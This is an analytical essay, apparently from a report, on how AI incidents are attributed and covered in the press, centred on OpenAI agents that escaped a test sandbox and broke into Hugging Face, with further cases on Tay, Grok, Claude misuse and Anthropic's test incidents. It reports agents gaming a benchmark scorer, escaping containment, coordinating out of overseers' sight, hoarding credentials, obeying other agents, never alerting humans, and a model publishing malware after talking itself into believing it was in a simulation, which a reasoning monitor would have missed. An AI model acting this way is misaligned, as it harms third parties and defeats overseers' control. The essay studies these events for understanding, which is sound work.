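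Those intuitions would be only partly right for AI. People would be right to treat a misaligned act as revealing, but because copies share what they learned in training, not because of bad character. They would be wrong to excuse a prompt injection as a temporary lapse, because the assistant's difficulty in telling instructions from data is constant, whether or not anyone exploits it.

People may also not credit a machine with integrity at all. In Carro and Lagnado's blame experiments, participants blamed an AI that hacked a bank to gain power about as much as one that did so to meet a harmless request. If motives matter as little for trust, the contrast between the two accountants may apply only to the company, whose managers can fail to prevent an incident and also lie about it.

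### From cars to chatbots and agents

Direct comparisons of trust in cars and chatbots are hard to find. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) included both, but its purpose was to test questionnaires. Participants watched videos of an automated car and a chatbot that behaved either well or badly. In the bad versions, which involved no attacker, the car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers classed the car as high-risk and the chatbot as low-risk based on the possible consequences of each failure.

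Two findings from the car studies seem likely to hold for AI agents, because neither depends much on anything specific to cars. Trust falls after a failure that people can see, and a company loses less trust if it responds openly and promptly. The size of the fall may not carry over. A passenger may fear for their life when the dashboard fails, whereas the owner of an office assistant that leaks data fears embarrassment or a lawsuit. An agent that controls a bank account or a power station would be closer to the car.

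The timing also differs, because the attack on Vehicle X came with a beeping alarm, while a hijacked assistant may send files for weeks while doing its ordinary work well. Its owner would meanwhile keep trusting it too much. The owner would probably learn of the harm and a proposed cause together later, from a company statement or a headline.

Participants mostly confined their distrust to Vehicle X, which could also be a mistake with AI. Two makes of car may have little software in common, but assistants sold under different brands may run on the same underlying model. If that model learned a harmful tendency in training, a customer who switches brands may end up with the same fault. As Chocron and colleagues point out, people affected by an agent often cannot see which company's model it runs on. To judge how far to trust an assistant, customers would need to know this as well as the cause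 of the incident.

### How much the word "rogue" should change a reader's mind

Marcinkiewicz and colleagues told all participants that Vehicle X had suffered a cyberattack, but newspaper readers may have only a headline containing the word "rogue". How much that word should affect their trust depends on how common misalignment is and how selectively journalists use it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI incidents are cases of misalignment and the other 900 have different causes, such as hijacking, misuse or wrong settings. Suppose also that journalists write "rogue" in 80% of the reports about misalignment. The table compares two possible habits for reports about the other 900 incidents.

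| Use of "rogue" for other incidents | Misalignment reports with the word | Other reports with the word | Chance of misalignment if the word appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 540 | 80 / 620 ≈ 13% | 20 / 380 ≈ 5% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 80 / 170 ≈ 47% | 20 / 830 ≈ 2% |

Before seeing the headline, a reader should put the chance of misalignment at 10%. If journalists use the word loosely, seeing it raises the chance only to about 13%, and the reader has learned almost nothing about the cause. If they use it sparingly, the chance rises to about 47%. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

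odds after seeing the word = odds before × (how often the word appears for misalignment / how often it appears for other causes)

Before the word appears, the odds of misalignment are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Loose use of the word multiplies those odds by 80/60, or about 1.3, and sparing use multiplies them by 80/10, or 8. Even when journalists use the word sparingly, misalignment is still slightly less likely than not, because the other causes are so much more common. To make it more likely than not, they would have to use the word for misalignment at more than nine times the rate they use it for everything else.

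The real percentages are unknown, and the result is sensitive to them. If 30% of incidents were misalignment, loose use of the word would raise the chance of misalignment from 30% to 36%, and sparing use would raise it to 77%. The word still adds little when writers apply it to most incidents. A reader who sees the word and loses trust in every copy of a model is reacting as though misalignment were certain.

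A plain statement of the cause could inform readers much better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 reports are about misalignment, and that journalists wrote "investigators found no sign of an attacker or a malicious user, and the system's settings were correct" in 80% of those and mistakenly in 2% of the others. The sentence would appear in 80 reports on misalignment and 18 on other causes, so a reader who saw it could put the chance of misalignment at about 82%.

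## The Hugging Face break-in: one incident, two explanations

In July 2026, reporters covered a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, before anyone could tell them whose AI agents had done it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then announced that the agents were its own. Because only the explanation changed, the coverage shows how journalists interpreted two accounts of the same event. An accurate account matters because the incident has since been cited in bills, lawsuits and campaign messages.

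### An attack with no known attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. The intruder uploaded a dataset containing malicious code, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through internal systems. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the models and datasets the public downloads.

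Hugging Face's logs held more than 17,000 events from the attack, and the company concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the operation "end to end". It did not know who had sent the agents or which model powered them, but said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Either would have pointed to misuse, in which a person deliberately sent an agent to break in. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

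Neither guess was right. The disclosure did not mention a third possibility, that a developer's own models had attacked the company without anybody wanting them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, DW).

Hugging Face had only the victim's half of the split evidence that Chocron and colleagues describe, and OpenAI had the other half. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the same point, saying the two companies' disclosures described one intrusion "from opposite ends".

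### OpenAI's explanation

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off its usual filters to see the most they could do.

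The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, where they could install software packages but not browse the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

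The two companies' accounts did not quite match at first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials, while Hugging Face had traced the break-in to a malicious dataset. According to later reports, both were involved, as the agents had found working credentials on July 10 and used the dataset the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, revealed that the trouble had begun two months before the break-in.

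| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to the two companies |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in OpenAI's package service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents makes the package service crash |
| By July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which also erases the agents' messages, and restarted its tests; agents set up a new message board |
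| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 13–19 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The people leading OpenAI's security response to the July crash did not know about the message board or how much the agents were using it, although colleagues had seen signs of both in May.

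### What changed in the coverage

This comparison covers six articles about Hugging Face's disclosure and eight that followed OpenAI's announcement. It is small and informal, so it cannot show how the press as a whole behaved.

| | Before OpenAI's announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subject of the headline | Hugging Face, or an AI agent | OpenAI, or its model |
| Who was behind the agent | Unnamed attackers | Nobody |
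| Motive implied | Theft, or none given | Cheating on a test, or a will of its own |
| Remedies suggested | Patches, new credentials, AI tools for defenders | Better isolation and monitoring, fuller disclosure |

An AI agent featured prominently in both periods. Help Net Security's headline *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) appeared on July 20 and would have been just as accurate two days later. The same is true of Underhill's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (2026). When a headline names an AI agent as the culprit, readers therefore learn little about whether a person sent the agent.

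The early articles mentioned that person further down. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to "the attacker's agents" and ended with a warning about nation-state hackers and cybercriminals. Paganini's *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (2026) attributed the credential theft to "the attackers", although its headline could suggest that agents had turned on somebody by themselves. TechRadar's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026) described both attackers who hid the code and an agent that chose its targets "entirely on its own".

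Under the coding scheme proposed earlier, most of these articles would count as overconfident rather than wrong, because nobody had yet established that there were human attackers. Even that may be too harsh, since security specialists often use "attacker" for any intruder, human or not, and Hugging Face had used the word in its own disclosure. Coders would have to decide whether readers take it to mean a person.

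After July 21, news coverage stopped mentioning attackers and began using the word "rogue". Fatimah wrote in a headline that OpenAI said its model "went rogue". Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote for *Scientific American* that the agent "ran amok". NPR published an Associated Press explainer under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). All three headlines attribute the idea to OpenAI, but its announcement doesn't contain the word "rogue". The announcement used "hyperfocused", which journalists replaced with a word that sounds much more like rebellion.

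Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the same announcement without the word "rogue", as did The Record. Other coverage went further. In early August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) was promoted with a summary in which the model hacked the company "on its own", and The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) ran under the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own".

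SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face Hacked in Autonomous AI Attack* gives both explanations. The body of the article attributes the break-in to attackers using an AI framework. An update at the end attributes it to OpenAI's models going rogue in a test, but the paragraphs above still describe the attackers. Anyone who stopped reading before the update would have wrongly believed that those attackers existed.

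The change can't all be attributed to the new explanation. Five of the six early articles came from technology and security publications, while most of the later ones came from general news outlets, which write for different readers. Axios is the only outlet with a separate article in each group, and it used "rogue" in neither. OpenAI is far more famous than Hugging Face, and its name alone would have drawn reporters, so the arrival of general news outlets isn't clear evidence for the prediction about signal value.

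The early coverage also reached the incident databases. On July 20, a day before the public knew whose agent was responsible, the OECD's monitor recorded the case in an AI-generated entry titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). The title was true, but it would fit a criminal's tool as well as a misaligned model, so anyone counting causes from such entries would need to check what investigators learned later.

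### Which remedies survived the new explanation

Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alerts. These repairs made sense whoever the attacker was, because they would make another break-in harder. Its report to law enforcement depended much more on the first explanation. After Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

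Another early lesson concerned safeguards on commercial AI. Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their filters could not tell an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and advised other companies to have their own model ready. That advice still holds. But the July 16 disclosure contrasted defenders blocked by safeguards with an attacker "bound by no usage policy", and the attacker turned out to be a set of models whose own developer had relaxed their safeguards.

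The guess about an open-weight model could have had political effects too. Axios reported on July 20 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If the public had kept believing that such a model attacked Hugging Face, supporters of a ban would have had a vivid but false example.

After July 21, attention moved from Hugging Face's defences to OpenAI's. For *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, also in *Scientific American*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed several specialists the day after the announcement. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of a security start-up, thought OpenAI should have completely isolated its test environment from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard criticised the monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail about how the attack happened, including how the model rationalised its behaviour.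 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

### What investigators found in August

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a copy of the main message board.

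OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all copies of a few models and each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found ways to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although the July headlines mostly referred to a single model or agent. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

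The attack began as an attempt to cheat. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program. But ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into using the flaw specified in the task. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

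Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But some had read the research paper describing the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the flags. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, tamper with the records of their own actions, and find out how the scorer worked.

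Agents hoped that Hugging Face's private datasets would contain records of earlier attempts at such tests, from which they could learn about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
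| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, but these counts modify the July story that the models broke in to steal the answers. OpenAI's August account still puts more weight on agents looking for solutions, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

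The table is best treated as approximate. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators said that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

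These limits explain why Lemieux and Abouzeid were more certain about who carried out the attack than about why. Logs and credentials tie the agents to it. The evidence about motive is a large body of text the agents wrote, summarised mainly by another copy of one of the models. Still, the same aim appears in the agents' reasoning, in their messages and in the projects they spent their time on, so it is the best-supported explanation so far.

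### Why this was neither hijacking nor hostility

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any outsider taking control of them. A phrase like "AI hack" obscures this, because it could also mean that someone hacked the agents. There was no attacker to remove to stop the behaviour, and OpenAI traced part of the cause to the model itself. Attempts to probe the system for hidden files and scoring code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI thinks the training may have reinforced them.

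The incident was misalignment combined with a containment failure, not misuse. OpenAI's researchers did ask the models to hack, but only to attack designated test programs, through a specified flaw, inside a closed environment.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. This is useful evidence because researchers changed the conditions and measured the result instead of relying on what agents wrote about themselves. "The model is misaligned" is therefore too simple an explanation, since the model's tendency to attack infrastructure depended heavily on how OpenAI had set it up.

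The incident does resemble hijacking in one respect, because agents took instructions from one another with little suspicion. In OpenAI's account, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, much as a hijacked office assistant obeys a stranger's email. But the sender was another of OpenAI's agents, not an outside attacker, and had no more authority than the agent it was directing.

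The word "rogue" can also suggest hatred of people, but the investigation found no sign of that. The agents' reasoning was mostly about scores, flags and software. While agents in the same group were breaking into a company's servers, one that had gained access to email credentials proposed sending a single polite message to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

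The agents were still not benign. Many acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It found that they were indifferent to other people's property and permission, which can do a great deal of damage even without hostility.

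Some agents also went beyond their own tests, gathering credentials and access because these might be useful to the group later. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. Specialists worry more about an AI that collects resources for no immediate purpose than about one that takes a single shortcut. In this incident, taking shortcuts led to collecting resources within days. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that the public may not give this development much weight when assigning blame.

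### The dispute over "rogue"

Specialists began arguing about the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's announcement. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that its way out was to cheat. Woodward was right that the goal came from OpenAI, but the August evidence counts against his claim that the agents just did what they were asked. They were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. They discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it, and some gave up their own chances for the group, which no one had asked them to do.

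Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a description of behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had developed malicious goals. This usage fits the facts best, but Hobbhahn had to explain it, and a headline has no room for an explanation. A hijacked assistant also behaves in ways its developer never intended, so even readers who know Hobbhahn's definition cannot tell from the word alone that there was no attacker. The word is also hard to avoid. Stokel-Walker's article in *Scientific American* questions it, yet the magazine titled the page "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack" for search engines.

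Khlaaf objects that the term "rogue" excuses OpenAI. The term does draw attention away from what the company did wrong. OpenAI relaxed the models' safeguards, gave them a route to the package service, restarted its tests after the July crash without understanding what the agents had been doing, and did not run its usual monitoring of their reasoning on these tests. NPR's headline, which said OpenAI "blamed" its models, could suggest that the company was making this excuse itself, although OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that it needed stronger protections.

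It is less certain that the word lowers the blame people assign to a company, because Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed a careless developer. Most of the headlines also named OpenAI alongside its model, so few readers could have missed whose model it was. And an account that mentioned only the company's carelessness would leave out the model's tendency to cheat and to follow other agents. A better-sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have removed that tendency.

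Newport and Higgins criticise journalists for accepting what they see as an industry story. The criticism is partly fair for the first five weeks. Hugging Face could confirm what the agents had done to its systems, but nearly everything the public knew about why they had done it came from OpenAI, which had an interest in how people understood the incident. OpenAI's announcement also promoted AI for cyber defence and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Delangue concluded that AI safety needs openness, a view that suits Hugging Face as a company built on open models.

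Some coverage encouraged this sense of a ready-made plot. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page follow-up report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". But the criticism doesn't apply to the whole press. The Record pointed out what OpenAI had left unsaid, Stokel-Walker found specialists who disagreed, and Fortune reported the pressure for disclosure. Still, journalists themselves added the most misleading word to what OpenAI had published. Although the August investigation depended on OpenAI's data, it supports the main claim that the agents acted without anyone directing them, and that claim can be true even if OpenAI benefits from it.

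Others see the incident as an early case of the loss of control that safety researchers had warned about. OpenAI came close to this view in August, when it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Good evidence supports this view. Agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves, got around technical barriers and reached the internet, and for weeks the people in charge did not understand what was happening. After Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

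The loss was temporary, though. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and OpenAI later stopped the tests and locked the research model away. The agents also coordinated poorly at times, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had tools that could probably have prevented the attack but was not using them on these tests.

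## How companies explain incidents: hackers, models or their own mistakes

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI blamed both its models and its own weak protections. Other companies have blamed outside attackers, employees or a contractor for what their AI systems did. A company has a stake in how it explains its own incident, because the explanation affects how much people blame it and whether they keep using its products.

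### What a company gains by choosing a culprit

Public relations researchers have studied this problem in other industries for decades. The best-known theory is W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, which applies attribution theory to organisations. If people hold an organisation responsible for a crisis, they become angry, think less of it and may stop buying from it.

*Crisis Management and Communications*, a 2007 overview by Coombs for the Institute for Public Relations, sorts crises into three groups by how responsible people hold the organisation. Responsibility is minimal when the organisation is a victim, for example of product tampering by an outsider. It is low when equipment or technology caused an accident, and strong when the organisation could have prevented the harm. Coombs puts human error in this last group, along with managers breaking the law or putting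 people at risk. A history of similar crises or a bad reputation makes people hold the organisation more responsible in every group.

A hijacked AI fits the first group and a badly configured test environment fits the third. A misaligned model is harder to place. The nearest match is "technical error", but Coombs had failing equipment in mind, and a model that picks a harmful method has not exactly broken down. The gains and losses in this table are inferences from the theory and from the research on trust, not measurements.

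| What the company blames | Nearest type of crisis | Responsibility in Coombs's theory | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker | Tampering | Minimal | The company looks like a victim | It looks dishonest if there was no attacker |
| The model | Technical error | Low | No employee or manager looks at fault | Customers may distrust every copy of the model |
| Its own controls | Human error | Strong | The model looks sound and the repair looks easy | The company looks careless |

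An AI developer may do itself less damage by admitting to carelessness than by blaming its model, even though blaming the model would shift responsibility away from its staff. A harmful tendency in the model affects everything the developer sells, whereas engineers can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon.

It is also unclear whether the public treats a model's failure as a low-responsibility accident. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), a marketing study, started from the hypothesis that consumers react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's. By contrast, Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed the developer of an AI that chose to rob a bank, although the developer had also tested the AI poorly. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' responses and the resulting coverage, and found that several of the standard strategies can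 work for AI too.

Blaming an attacker is the best option if it is true and a dangerous one if it isn't. Coombs, in *State of Crisis Communication*, warns that denying responsibility makes the damage worse if the organisation later turns out to have had even a small part in the crisis. Coombs therefore advises against denial whenever responsibility is uncertain. But a company might still be tempted. Suppose, with invented figures, that blaming an attacker costs it 10 points of reputation if the story holds and 60 if the story collapses, while admitting its own mistake costs 30. If p is the chance of collapse, blaming an attacker is cheaper on average when:

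10 × (1 − p) + 60 × p < 30

This holds for any p below 0.4. The relevant probability is the chance that somebody exposes the story, which can be much lower than the chance that the story is wrong. After an AI incident, the company often has the only detailed records, so it may run little risk by presenting a guess as a finding.

The standard advice to speak early can also conflict with the standard advice to be accurate. Experiments have repeatedly found that an organisation suffers less damage when it discloses a crisis before anyone else does. Coombs's 2007 overview recommends both responding within an hour and being accurate. A company can often establish quickly that its AI system did something, but may need months to find out why, so an early statement is likely to get the cause wrong.

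### Tay and Grok

In March 2016, Microsoft released an experimental Twitter chatbot called Tay that was meant to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day it was posting offensive messages. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not having foreseen the attack.

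Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld gave the explanation many people believed, that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases it repeated. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, led with the apology and described a research project that "went awry", but the headline did not explain what had gone wrong.

The word "attack" suggests hijacking, but these people talked to a public chatbot as anyone could. Misuse is the better term if Tay only repeated what they typed. If it also stored their phrases and used them with other people, the case is closer to the corrupted memory that Ahad and colleagues studied. Either way, Microsoft had chosen to let strangers teach its chatbot, and removing these users would not have changed that.

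Elon Musk's company xAI has had to explain several incidents involving its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the standing text a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it, included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

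On May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, but did not name the person. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory* voiced suspicion of Musk but acknowledged that there was no proof. The suspicion may be right, but it had no more public evidence behind it than xAI's hint that an unnamed insider was to blame.

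In this case the public knew that Grok misbehaved because it was following the instructions in its prompt, but not who was responsible. With AI agents, the reverse is usually true. If xAI's account is right, the fix was to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and retraining the model would not have helped.

xAI's explanation changed after another incident that July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages, including "Heil Hitler". Musk first wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, as Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants on rogue X users* reported. The Grok team later traced the behaviour to an update that xAI had made to its own code on the night of July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* noted that some of the Nazi references had appeared without any prompting. Both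 explanations could be partly true, since the update may have made Grok easier to manipulate. But manipulation cannot account for the replies that nobody had asked for.

When Grok later praised Musk absurdly, he again blamed users, this time for "adversarial prompting". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* pointed out that many of the questions had been straightforward. On Coombs's theory, people should hold xAI more responsible after each repeated incident, whatever the cause, so even a true claim of manipulation might now help the company little.

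Within two months, Engadget used the word "rogue" for both a piece of text and a group of people in stories about the same chatbot. In May, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* called the change to the prompt a "rogue update", and in July an Engadget headline referred to "rogue" users.

### Spying with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November. Anthropic treated the case as misuse. The hackers had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security firm, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, and Claude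 then did 80% to 90% of the work.

That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not who wanted the break-ins. A hired burglar may do nearly all the work of a burglary that somebody else planned. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* explains that human operators set the high-level goals and Claude broke them down into tasks such as scanning for weaknesses and testing stolen passwords.

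News coverage repeated Anthropic's explanation but gave its two halves different weight. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) made the hackers the subject of the headline, then began the story with a campaign "conducted largely autonomously by AI". eSecurity Planet wrote that autonomous agents had "orchestrated" most of the campaign. That verb, taken from the title of Anthropic's own report, normally describes what the planner of an operation does. A reader who saw only the report's title could easily think that Claude had organised the spying.

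Blaming a foreign state suited Anthropic because it made the company look almost like a victim itself. The explanation still appears to be true, and Anthropic did not hide that its safeguards had failed to stop Claude from helping.

Readers had less information about an attack on a government in the Asia-Pacific region, which the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026. In *Rogue AI: Should We Be Worried?*, the education consultant Leon Furze (2026) summarises the findings of Dream, the security firm that discovered the attack. Over four days, up to eight AI agents working in parallel compromised 85 government accounts and gained access to more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream considered it the first observed cyberattack on a government that agents carried out autonomously from start to finish.

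Furze lists this attack with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of "rogue" agents, and puts the word in quotation marks. But somebody had assembled the system from two freely available agent frameworks, which suggests misuse. The phrase "autonomous from start to finish" describes how the agents worked after the attack began and doesn't identify who started it.

### Anthropic's test incidents

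Anthropic's 2026 incidents are the clearest record of a company changing its mind. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its security test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

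Irregular, an outside testing company, built the tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it through a test. Anthropic argued that Claude had done what the exercise required while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief about where it was.

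The evidence for that belief was mostly what the models had written as they worked. In the most serious example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. To open an account it needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for a number, but failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available.

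In July, Anthropic already thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The full revision followed in September, when Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning (reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

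The September conclusions are better supported because Anthropic ran experiments as well as reading transcripts. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic's account in July | What the September tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real but carried on | It attacked much less often when given signs that it had no permission |
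| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | It believed it was in a simulation | Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed its actions, until the evidence was unmistakable |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it realised the target was real | It kept attacking in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |

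The last row matters because Anthropic had listed that model's decision to stop as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism" that this type of risk can be overcome. That good outcome in a single run was weak evidence. The Mythos 5 result counts more heavily against the July explanation. If a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening the belief should have reduced the attacks, but it mostly did not.

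Anthropic acknowledged in September that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also tested whether monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning would have caught them. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's written insistence that nothing was real.

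The revision added misalignment as a cause but kept the containment failure, because Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, although Anthropic sells the models it is judging. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training.

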